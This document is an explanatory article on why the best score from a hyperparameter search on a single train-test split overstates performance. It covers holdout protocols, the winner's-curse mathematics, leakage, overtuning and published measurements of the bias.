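# Reporting a tuned model's score from a single train-test split: why the best result of a search is optimistic, and the alternatives

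## What does a score on one train-test split measure?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to predict labels from examples whose labels people already know. To estimate how well it will do on new examples, researchers usually set part of the data aside before training and test the finished model on that part. This is called the holdout method. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the usual version, which randomly assigns about two thirds of the data to a training set and one third to a test set. The fraction of correct predictions on the test set is then an estimate of the model's accuracy. Researchers don't use the score on the training data for this, because a model that had only memorised its examples would score very well.

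That recipe assumes that everything else about the model is already settled, which is rarely true. A learning algorithm fits the model's parameters (such as the weights of a neural network) to the training data, but a person or a program has to set the hyperparameters beforehand, such as the learning rate or the maximum depth of a decision tree. A configuration is one complete set of the choices made before training, including architecture and preprocessing. Researchers try several configurations and keep the best, and the number they try is the search budget. They normally compare configurations on a validation set, a portion of the data kept separate from the training and test sets.

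Suppose a company wants to sell an instrument that sorts images of blood cells into normal and abnormal. It has 10,000 labelled images and splits them at random into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Its engineers train a classifier under each of 50 configurations. Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so changing the seed gives a slightly different model even when the configuration is the same. Fifty configurations was a generous budget a few years ago. Varoquaux, in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, reports that authors at those two conferences typically set three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 model fits, and that almost half of those who tuned did it by hand.

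Configuration 31 wins, and its model labels 90% of the test images correctly. What is that 90% an estimate of?

### Three things the 90% might mean

Write $\mathrm{acc}(m)$ for the true accuracy of a model $m$, meaning the probability that it correctly labels a fresh image from the same source. Let $D$ be the 9,000 images outside the test set, $T(D,\lambda)$ the model that results from training configuration $\lambda$ on the training part of $D$, and $\hat\lambda(D)$ the configuration that the search picks when it has $D$ to work with. The 90% could then stand for any of these:

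- $\mathrm{acc}(T(D,\lambda_{31}))$, the true performance of this fitted model. The data, the configuration and the seed are all settled, and only the future images vary.
- $\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\mathrm{acc}(T(D',\lambda_{31}))]$, the average performance of models trained this way on new samples $D'$ of the same size. Configuration 31 stays, but the training images (and the seed) change.
- $\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\mathrm{acc}(T(D',\hat\lambda(D')))]$, the performance of the whole tuning procedure. Each new sample gets its own search over the 50 configurations, which may well end somewhere other than configuration 31.

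Which of these quantities matters depends on how the result will be used. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) contrasts the blood-cell instrument with an email program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. The instrument ships with one classifier, so its maker needs that classifier's accuracy. The email company ships a learning algorithm that will build a different classifier for every customer, so it needs the algorithm's average accuracy. If the program also tuned itself on each customer's mail, the company would need the performance of the tuning procedure.

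Researchers are mostly in the email company's position. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the same division between a practitioner deploying a specific model and a researcher comparing fitting algorithms. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also treat the hyperparameter search as part of what is being compared, since the search involves random choices and rerunning it can return a different model. So "method X reaches 90%" reads as a claim about a method, even though the experiment behind it often scored one model.

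How much that gap matters varies. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, note that the difference between a fitted model's error and the average error over training samples is often negligible for the purpose of building confidence intervals. It can be substantial for very flexible learners, such as random forests on data with many features. (They define a learning algorithm broadly enough to include tuning, which makes the tuning procedure's performance a special case of the average over training samples.)

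### Three protocols

Under protocol A, the engineers tune and report on the same data. They score all 50 models on the 1,000 test images and publish the highest score. That score is biased upwards, because each score reflects both the model's true accuracy and luck in which images landed in the test set, and picking the highest favours models that had good luck. The engineers are also following protocol A if they choose a model on the validation set and then report its validation score. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a score used to choose a pipeline is a selection criterion, and a subset used to decide when training stops is development data, whatever its label.

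Under protocol B, the engineers choose among the 50 configurations by validation score, freeze the winner, and run it on the test images once. *Nested Resampling*, a set of university lecture slides from Introduction to Machine Learning, calls this the untouched test set principle. The resulting score is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's accuracy because the test images had no influence on which model won. Given the winner, each test image is still a fresh draw, which the model gets right with probability $p = \mathrm{acc}(m)$, so the average over 1,000 such draws has expectation $p$. This argument fails for protocol A because the test images determine the winner. Configuration 31 came top on those images, which is itself evidence that they happened to suit it.

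The search budget therefore does not bias a protocol B score. If the engineers tried 50,000 configurations on the validation set, the winner's validation score would be badly inflated and the model might be worse than they hoped, but the single test score would still be an unbiased estimate of the performance of the model they froze.

However, the score is unbiased only for the one model fitted on this split. A different split would have produced different training images, a different 1,000 test images and perhaps a different winning model, and nobody can tell from a single score how much the result would have changed. The score also doesn't apply to a model that the engineers retrain afterwards. Raschka sees no reason to withhold the test data from the algorithm once the engineers have their estimate, since more data will usually help, but Baygin and colleagues point out that nobody has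 independently tested the refitted model.

Protocol B also stops being protocol B as soon as anyone acts on the test result. An engineer who tries five random splits and reports the one with the best test score has gone back to taking a maximum. The same goes for seeds. *Seed hacking* is the name that *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses for picking the few seeds that make a proposed method look better than its baseline, by analogy with p-hacking in statistics. (Choosing a seed by its validation score is another matter. That only makes the search larger, and the test score survives it.)

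The decision to publish is harder to police, because it can bias a literature even when every team behaved well. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, model a field where teams publish only if their accuracy clears a threshold. They wanted to explain why reported accuracy falls as the sample grows in published studies that predict brain disorders, when more data should improve a properly trained model or at worst leave it unchanged. They attribute this to a mixture of publication bias and overfitting to test sets, both of which are strongest in small samples, and it is not easy to tell from the published scores alone how much each contributes. In machine learning for the equations of fluid flow, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reports that, of 232 abstracts that mention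 experimental results, 220 mention only positive ones and none mentions only negative ones. This count cannot show how many failures went unpublished, but it would be surprising if the field published everything it found.

Protocol C repeats both the division and the tuning, say ten times. In each round, the engineers randomly divide all 10,000 images again, run a new search over the 50 configurations, and score that round's winner on that round's test images. The average of the ten scores estimates how well the tuning procedure performs at the training size the division allows, which is a little below the full 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues define the target of a benchmark in a similar way, and nested cross-validation is a systematic version of Protocol C.

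The engineers have to repeat both the split and the search in each round. If they redivide the images but keep configuration 31, the new test sets will include images that helped to choose it, which brings back some of protocol A's bias. Ten rounds of 50 configurations take 500 training runs, whereas protocol B needed 50. Bouthillier and colleagues give this amount of computation as the reason deep-learning researchers fall back on a fixed train, validation and test split. Protocol C also doesn't give the instrument maker a score for the particular classifier it ships, since the ten rounds may select ten different configurations.

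### Leakage and selection

Data leakage means that information from the test examples enters training, so the model has in effect already seen part of the test. Choosing among the 50 models by test score can leave all of them free of leakage, because the test information affects only the choice.

Writers do not always distinguish leakage from selection on test scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) counts such selection as one of four classes of leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measures five leakage mechanisms but leaves out hyperparameter search because tuning would "add another selection layer". The narrower definition of leakage, which excludes selection, is more helpful here because the two problems have different remedies. Sharma's rule against leakage is to split the data first, then fit every data-dependent step inside the training portion. The blood-cell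 engineers could follow that rule for all 50 models and still score every one on the same test set.

The harm from leakage also varies widely. Sharma compared leaky and clean versions of the same pipeline 600 times, over eight datasets, using ROC-AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). Computing the means and variances for rescaling from the whole dataset, including test rows, changed the score by about a hundredth of a point on average. Copying a fifth of the test examples into the training set added 1.5 points. Replacing each category with its average label, computed with test labels included, added 2.4 points. Across 2,047 datasets, Roth likewise found almost no inflation from fitting scalers on all the data. In Sharma's benchmark at least, the larger increases came from leaking test labels or whole test examples into training.

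One of Sharma's five mechanisms uses all the labels to pick the most predictive features before the split, which is selection on test data. It is also leakage, because the selected features then go into the model. This mechanism added 1.9 points.

### The sampling error of one test score

Even a flawless run of protocol B leaves the engineers with a noisy number. If the model is right on each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the count of correct answers among $n$ test images follows a binomial distribution with variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ gives the accuracy, whose standard error is therefore

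$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In practice, one substitutes the observed accuracy for $p$. At 90% accuracy and 1,000 test images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000} \approx 0.0095$, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about plus or minus 1.9 points, so the engineers' 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 88% to 92%. With 10,000 test images, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 0.6 points. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many test images.

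The same arithmetic explains why publishing only high scores distorts small studies most. Suppose many teams test models whose true accuracy is exactly 90%, and only those that observe more than 90% publish. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard errors above the middle, so the published scores would overstate the true accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points with 1,000 test examples per team and about 2.4 points with 100.

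Bouthillier and colleagues compared the binomial formula with the spread they saw when they resampled the data in three classification tasks, and found a close match. The formula assumes that test examples are independent, so the blood-cell engineers should worry if many of their images come from the same patients. Baygin and colleagues work through a case with 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. If segments from one person have a correlation of 0.6, the 600 carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, that widens the interval from plus or minus 2.4 points to about plus or minus 8.5.

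The formula also covers only part of the uncertainty. Let $\hat a$ be the observed test accuracy, $m$ the fitted model and $\bar a$ the average accuracy of models trained this way on new samples. Then

$$\hat a - \bar a = \big(\hat a - \mathrm{acc}(m)\big) + \big(\mathrm{acc}(m) - \bar a\big).$$

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call the first bracket validation uncertainty, which comes from the finite test set, and the second training uncertainty, which comes from the particular training data. The binomial interval describes only validation uncertainty, which is usually the larger of the two for stable methods such as linear regression. A neural network's result also depends on its random starting weights, so a researcher has to train it more than once to find out which uncertainty is larger, as Dietterich pointed out in 1998.

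The interval is also valid only under protocol B. If an engineer draws plus or minus 1.9 points around the best of 50 test scores, the interval is centred on a number that is too high.

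## Why does the best of many scores overstate performance?

Protocol A's score is too high because luck helps to decide which configuration wins. Write $p_i$ for the true accuracy of configuration $i$ and $s_i$ for its accuracy on the test images. Then

$$s_i = p_i + e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is positive if the test images happened to suit that model and negative if they didn't. For a configuration that the engineers fixed in advance, the luck averages out to zero over repeated draws of the test set, so $\mathbb{E}[s_i] = p_i$. For the winner it doesn't.

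Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof. They write it for errors, where lower is better, but it works the same way for accuracies. Let $K$ be the search budget and $b$ the configuration with the highest true accuracy. The highest of the $K$ scores is at least as high as $b$'s score, because $b$'s score is one of them. Averaging over test sets gives

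$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_b] = p_b = \max_i p_i .$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the two sides are equal only if $b$ has the best score, or ties for it, on every test set.

The right-hand side is the best true accuracy in the pool. The winner's true accuracy can't exceed that and may well be lower, so on average the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by at least the gap between the two sides. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove this as a separate result in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*. The optimism of the reported score is the average gap between the winner's score and the winner's true accuracy.

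The proof doesn't assume that the noise has a particular distribution or that the scores are independent. Tsamardinos and colleagues compare the effect to multiple hypothesis testing, where a researcher who runs enough tests will find something significant by chance. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

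### Fifty equally good configurations

The inequality gives only the direction of the bias. To estimate its size, suppose that all 50 of the blood-cell engineers' configurations have a true accuracy of exactly 90% and that their models make mistakes independently of one another. Luck alone then decides which one scores best. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) remarks, winning and having the largest upward error "are the same event".

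With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and roughly follows a normal distribution. The highest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.25, a figure that follows from a table in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. So the engineers can expect to report

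$$90\% + 2.25 \times 0.95 \approx 92.1\%,$$

although none of their models is better than 90%. The usual 95% interval around 92.1% runs from about 90.4% to 93.8% and misses the truth.

The same calculation for other budgets and test sets gives these expected winning scores:

| Configurations tried | Average of the highest draw, in standard errors | Winning score, 1,000 test images | Winning score, 10,000 test images |
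|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.1% | 91.0% |

Even a tiny search inflates the best score. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example with three equally good options, where the best-looking one is overestimated by 0.85 standard errors on average.

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations tried. De la Pena and colleagues bound it by a multiple of $\sqrt{\log K / n}$ for $K$ configurations and $n$ test examples. Squaring $K$ therefore raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.4, while cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles it.

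The normal approximation is inaccurate on very small test sets, mostly because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With 50 configurations and 100 test images, it gives a winning score of 96.7%, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives about 96.1%. Viakhirev and colleagues found much larger discrepancies in an extreme case. They chose among eight classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, after testing each on a separate set of eight examples. For three such groups of classifiers, the normal model predicted that the winning score would exceed the best true accuracy by 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

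### Models that make the same mistakes

It is unrealistic to assume that the models make mistakes independently, because all 50 are tested on the same images and most are likely to misclassify a smudged one. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on about 18% of the images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, that share falls to about 4.5%.

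Suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$. One can then split each model's luck into a shared part and a private part, a standard device that *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) also uses:

$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of a score and $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ are independent standard normal draws. $Z_0$ describes how easy the test set is for everyone. It raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no influence on who wins, and it averages zero. Only the private parts compete:

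$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Z_i\big].$$

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to get the moments of ordered, equally correlated normal variables from those of uncorrelated ones. At $\rho = 0.75$, the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is one half, so the engineers' excess would fall from 2.1 points to 1.1, and they would report about 91.1%. With fifty near-copies of one model, correlated at 0.99, the excess would be only 0.2 points.

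Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much sharing a test set helps. They tested eight configurations of one language model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The configurations differed in sampling temperature, whether the prompt contained worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When the configurations each answered eight different questions, again 64 in total, the excess was 18.9 points, about six times as much. Having an eighth as many questions per configuration would alone account for a factor of about 2.8. Much of the rest presumably arises because the configurations no longer share the luck of getting easy or hard questions.

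### Real differences between configurations

The bias is greatest when all the configurations are equally good, because the luckiest one then always wins. If one configuration is clearly better than the others, it can win with average or even slightly bad luck. In the simulations in *The Optimizer's Curse*, the expected disappointment was smaller when the true values of the options were further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the simulated figures for the size of the effect, but the pattern remained.

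*Decision System Engineering* has a formula for this. Let $V$ be the variance of the error in each score, $m_K$ the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal draws, and $r$ the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences in quality. The winner's score then overstates the winner's own quality by

$$\sqrt{V(1-r)}\;m_K .$$

If the true accuracies of the 50 configurations vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, $r$ is about 0.82 and the optimism drops from 2.1 points to 0.9. This is one reason why the best score can be fairly reliable early in a search, when the search is discarding terrible learning rates, but less reliable at the end, when the remaining configurations perform about equally well.

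A threshold can produce the same kind of bias with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and adopt those that appear to help. Suppose a change really lowers accuracy by one point and the measurement has a standard error of one point. The system will usually reject the change. When the system adopts it, the measured effect is 1.5 points too high on average, so the change looks like a half-point gain.

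### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Everything so far assumes the 50 configurations were chosen before anyone saw a score. That is true of random search, which draws configurations without using earlier results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. A researcher who tunes by hand also uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

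Suppose a configuration gets a lucky score and the search then tries its neighbours. Their models will make similar predictions on the same images, so they will share some of the luck. Their scores are too high on average even before the best one is selected, and the step $\mathbb{E}[s_i] = p_i$ in the proof no longer holds for them. The number of training runs may then understate the extent of the search, because the relevant pool includes configurations that the search would have tried if the scores had been different.

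The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reviews two studies of it. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn compared Bayesian optimisation with random search on 64 datasets and found a larger gap between validation and test performance under Bayesian optimisation. The part of the gap they attributed to adaptation grew with the number of iterations. Larger validation sets shrank the part due to selecting the best score, but the adaptive part could persist. In an earlier study of 17 datasets, Fabris and Freitas found no significant relation between the number of iterations and the gap.

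### A million classifiers on random labels

Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, generated 100 examples and labelled each by the equivalent of a coin toss, so every possible classifier had a true accuracy of exactly 50%. They then scored up to a million classifiers on these examples by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all the examples but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each example. The classifiers were all variants of regularised least squares built around randomly placed centres, and a closed-form shortcut made scoring so many possible.

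The second column below gives the best accuracy they found. The last two columns give the normal calculation's predictions, first with the binomial standard error for 100 examples (5 points), then with a standard error of 7.6 points, chosen here to fit their results.

| Classifiers tried | Best leave-one-out accuracy | Predicted, standard error 5.0 | Predicted, standard error 7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
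| 10 | 61.9% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 62.5% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.8% | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 69.3% | 79.3% |
| 100,000 | 83.2% | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 85.6% | 74.3% | 87.0% |

The best score rises with the budget almost exactly as theory predicts for independent normal draws, but the scores' spread is 1.5 times what the binomial formula gives. The last row comes from a single run, so its poorer fit means little. The extra spread probably arises because the 100 models inside one leave-one-out run are nearly identical, so their errors tend to be correlated. Rao and colleagues also blame the high variance of leave-one-out scores. Using the binomial standard error in the best-of-many formula for a leave-one-out search is therefore likely to underestimate the bias.

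The effect was smaller on real data. Rao and colleagues split five standard benchmark datasets in half, chose a classifier by its leave-one-out error on one half and tested it on the other. With 100 candidates, the chosen classifier's error on the second half was 3 to 10 points higher than its leave-one-out error, depending on the dataset. With 2,000, it was 3.5 to 13 points higher. Testing twenty times as many classifiers added between 0.1 and 3 points to the gap, as one would expect if many of the extra classifiers were clearly worse than those already tried or nearly identical to them.

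Searching over input features also inflates the best score. With 100 randomly labelled examples, choosing four features greedily by leave-one-out accuracy gave an apparent accuracy of 59% when there were eight features to choose from and 71% when there were 128. The same team had met this problem while building a detector for colon polyps in CT scans. Their first classifier used 14 features, mostly suggested by medical experts, and found 94% of polyps in leave-one-out testing. It did about as well on newly collected scans. They then added 20 more features with less medical motivation and ran the selection again. The new classifier, also with 14 features, found 100% of polyps in leave-one-out testing at a similar rate of false alarms, but performed significantly worse on test sets.

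### An inflated number and a worse choice

Besides reporting an inflated score, the search for a polyp detector may choose the wrong model. Either problem can occur without the other. If all 50 configurations are equally good, the winner's score is inflated by 2.1 points, but the engineers lose nothing by shipping it. Under protocol B, a poor choice on the validation set makes the detector worse than it could have been, but the published score is still unbiased.

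Viakhirev and colleagues measured both harms in the language-model experiment with 64 shared questions. The winning score was 3.1 points above the best true accuracy in the pool, and the winner's true accuracy was 0.4 points below that best, so the score overstated the winner's accuracy by about 3.5 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the two gaps were closer in size, at 1.2 points above and 0.9 below.

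Schneider and colleagues give separate names to these quantities. They work with errors, so lower is better. At step $t$ of a search, let $\lambda_t^*$ be the leader, meaning the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Let $\mathrm{val}(\lambda)$ be the validation error of a configuration and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ its true error on unlimited new data, with the training data held fixed. Then:

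- Meta-overfitting is $\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \mathrm{val}(\lambda_t^*)$, the amount by which the leader's validation error is too good.
- Overtuning is $\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$. It compares the current leader with the truly best leader the search has had.
- Relative overtuning divides overtuning by $\mathrm{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$, the largest true improvement over the first configuration that any leader achieved.
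- Test regret is $\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_s)$. It compares the current leader with every configuration tried, including those that never led.

Here is an invented search over five configurations with a validation set of only 200 images. All columns except relative overtuning are in percentage points.

| Step | Validation error | True error | Leader | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Test regret |
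|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.0 |

Configuration 3 has the lowest true error of the five, but the search never selects it because its validation error is high by chance. This creates test regret but not overtuning, since the search never selected configuration 3 and then replaced it with a worse one. At step 4, the search replaces a better configuration with one whose validation error is low by chance. Validation error falls by two points while true error rises by one, which is overtuning. Step 5 reverses half of that rise. An engineer who sees only the validation column would think the search had gone well throughout.

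In this trace, the search still beat its starting point, with a true error of 12.0% against 14.5%. A relative overtuning of 1 would mean that the search had lost all its gains, and a value above 1 would mean that the engineers would have done better to keep the first configuration. This happened in about a tenth of the searches Schneider and colleagues reanalysed. The ratio can look alarmingly large when there was little to gain, because its denominator is then close to zero.

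Overtuning can't happen without some meta-overfitting, since a search that used the true errors would never replace a leader with a worse configuration. Meta-overfitting can happen without overtuning, though. If every validation error were exactly three points too low, the ranking would still be correct and the search would choose the same configuration as it would using the true errors. A search without overtuning isn't necessarily good, either. Schneider and colleagues imagine one search that tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35%, and another that tries ten and ends with one at 22%, although an earlier leader had 20%. Only the second has overtuned, but it is the better search because its final configuration has the lower true error.

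In the data Schneider and colleagues analysed, two Bayesian optimisers were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but when they did, the relative loss was smaller. One of them also ended with significantly lower test regret. An adaptive search such as Bayesian optimisation may therefore produce both a more misleading validation score and a better model than random search.

### When the lowest validation error is the wrong choice

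The configuration with the highest validation score is often still the best guess at which one is truly best, even though its score is inflated. If every configuration's score is equally noisy, and both the true accuracies and the luck follow normal distributions, correcting for luck pulls each score towards the average by the same proportion and does not change their order.

Ng (1997), in *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, argues that when the pool of candidates is large and the validation data contain some noise, such as wrong labels, it can sometimes be better to choose a classifier whose validation error is not the lowest. Suppose that 10 of 200 validation images have wrong labels. A perfect classifier disagrees with all 10 and has a validation error of 5%. A classifier with a validation error of 4% disagrees with only eight labels, so it must match at least two of the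 wrong ones and therefore misclassify those two images. Such a coincidence is unlikely in a small pool, but in a pool of many thousands, some mediocre classifier may well match enough of the wrong labels to beat the perfect one.

Ng's remedy is an algorithm called LOOCVCV, which applies leave-one-out cross-validation to the selection step. As Schneider and colleagues describe it, the algorithm estimates the true error of the best of $n$ candidates for a range of values of $n$. It then finds the $n$ at which this estimate is lowest, because looking at more candidates than that does more harm than good, and picks the candidate at the corresponding percentile of the validation scores. For example, if the ideal number were 20 and the pool held 1,000, the algorithm would pick a candidate near the 48th-best score, the average rank of the best of 20 randomly drawn candidates.

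In Ng's experiments, which covered one domain, LOOCVCV consistently beat picking the candidate with the lowest validation error, even with fairly large validation sets. Schneider and colleagues add that LOOCVCV can be too cautious when the data contain little noise, and then sometimes does worse than picking the lowest error. It also requires a metric that averages over individual examples, which excludes ROC-AUC, and candidates drawn independently, which excludes Bayesian optimisation.

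## How large is the overstatement in practice?

The size of the bias depends on how similar the configurations' mistakes are and how much their true accuracies differ. Engineers rarely know either, but researchers can measure the overstatement by running a search, scoring its winner again on data the search did not use, and comparing the two scores.

### Tuning on data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the overstatement on artificial data, so they knew the true error in advance. They were concerned about studies of gene activity, which measured thousands of genes in very few patients. These studies seldom had enough patients to set some aside for testing, and one team had published only the lowest leave-one-out error it found while tuning.

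Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and 6,000 features. The features followed the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

They tuned two kinds of classifier on these datasets. The shrunken centroids method assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling both class averages towards the overall average. They tuned only the strength of this pull, choosing the value with the lowest error in 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The other classifier was a support vector machine with two tuned parameters, which they chose by leave-one-out error. They selected its three input features again within each fold, so the held-out sample could not influence the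 selection. They then trained each winning configuration on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average cross-validation error | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Winner's average true error | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Datasets with a cross-validation error below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Datasets where that error was over 20 points too low | 22.2% | 25.3% |

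So a researcher with nothing but noise had about a one-in-five chance of finding an error below 30%. (The paper's abstract gives 38% for the support vector machine instead of 22.2%. The lower figure fits better with the last row, because with a true error of 50%, an error below 30% and an error more than 20 points too low are nearly the same event.)

The binomial standard error for 40 samples is 7.9 points, so the shrunken centroids' bias of 12.2 points is roughly what the best of ten independent configurations would produce. The support vector machine's search covered a wide grid, but its bias of 8.3 points corresponds to the best of about four independent configurations, presumably because neighbouring settings gave almost the same classifier. Varma and Simon also warn that they simplified the support vector machine method they were imitating, which may have reduced the bias.

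Varma and Simon also tried nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning each time it leaves a sample out. On pure noise, where the true error is 50%, its estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%. On data where ten of the 6,000 features did differ between the classes, its estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both excesses to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the first one, because the true error on pure noise is 50% for any number of samples. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which, when the features carry no signal, biases the classifier towards the larger class and so towards the wrong answer.

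### Bias compared with the differences between algorithms

Pure noise is the worst case for this bias. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured the bias on thirteen standard benchmark datasets and asked whether it was large enough to change conclusions about which algorithm is best.

Their main classifier, kernel ridge regression, had just two hyperparameters. One controls how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance, and the other controls how strongly to smooth the result. They evaluated the classifier with two versions of 10-fold cross-validation. In the external version, they chose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, before running the cross-validation. In the internal version, they chose them again inside every fold.

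The external version had a lower average error on all thirteen datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The gap was largest on the breast cancer data, where the external version's error was 26.3% and the other version's was 27.5%.

A bias of one point matters when competing algorithms differ by less than that. Cawley and Talbot compared kernel ridge regression with two related classifiers, tuning all three separately on every training set. On the breast cancer data, the three error rates were within 0.22 points of each other. On seven of the thirteen datasets, the bias from external tuning was larger than the spread between the three classifiers. It was smaller than the spread on others, such as the artificial dataset ringnorm, where one classifier was 2.8 points worse than the best and the bias was only 0.04 points.

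Many published studies of these benchmarks had used another shortcut. Each benchmark came with a fixed series of training and test sets, usually 100 pairs. Researchers tuned on the first five training sets and used the median value of each hyperparameter for the whole series. On the heart disease data, this lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression from 16.7% to 15.7%, a much larger difference than the 0.14 percentage points separating the three fairly tuned classifiers.

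Cawley and Talbot then used this shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone. Kernel ridge regression came out significantly better than the other two methods across the thirteen datasets, although the three were statistically indistinguishable when all were tuned fairly. Using the shortcut for all three was not quite fair either, because on five datasets it favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than it favoured one of the other methods.

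Reusing test data explains only part of the shortcut's advantage. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment with artificial data in which no training set overlapped with any test set, and the shortcut still gave lower errors. The median of five hyperparameter choices is steadier than any single choice, so the hyperparameters really were better. But someone with a single training set can't take that median, so the lower error doesn't describe the error they would get.

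Margins can be just as narrow on public leaderboards. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined 22 leaderboards of the Therapeutics Data Commons, which rank models that predict how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drugs. The test sets are public, so teams can tune on them.

Koleiev and colleagues built models from gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. For each task, they chose the input features and hyperparameters twice, once by cross-validation on the training data and once, deliberately, using the test data. The models tuned by cross-validation reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, while those tuned on the test data reached the top three on ten, including five first places.

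The changes in score behind these rises were often modest. On a task about how easily molecules pass through a layer of intestinal cells, test-tuning lowered the average error from 0.288 to 0.269, about 6%, and moved the model from seventh place to second. On a task about which molecules cross into the brain, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.938 and the model moved from second to first. Test-tuning didn't always improve the model's rank. On one task the model stayed in 21st place, and on another it scored slightly worse and fell from 11th to 13th, so this search can't have fully exploited the test sets.

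A team can also tune on the test set by accident. Koleiev and colleagues found an example in the code for two highly ranked models by the same developer. A function call redivided the whole dataset before tuning, so the validation sets contained molecules from the official test set. After they corrected the call, one model fell from first to third on its leaderboard and the other from second to eighth.

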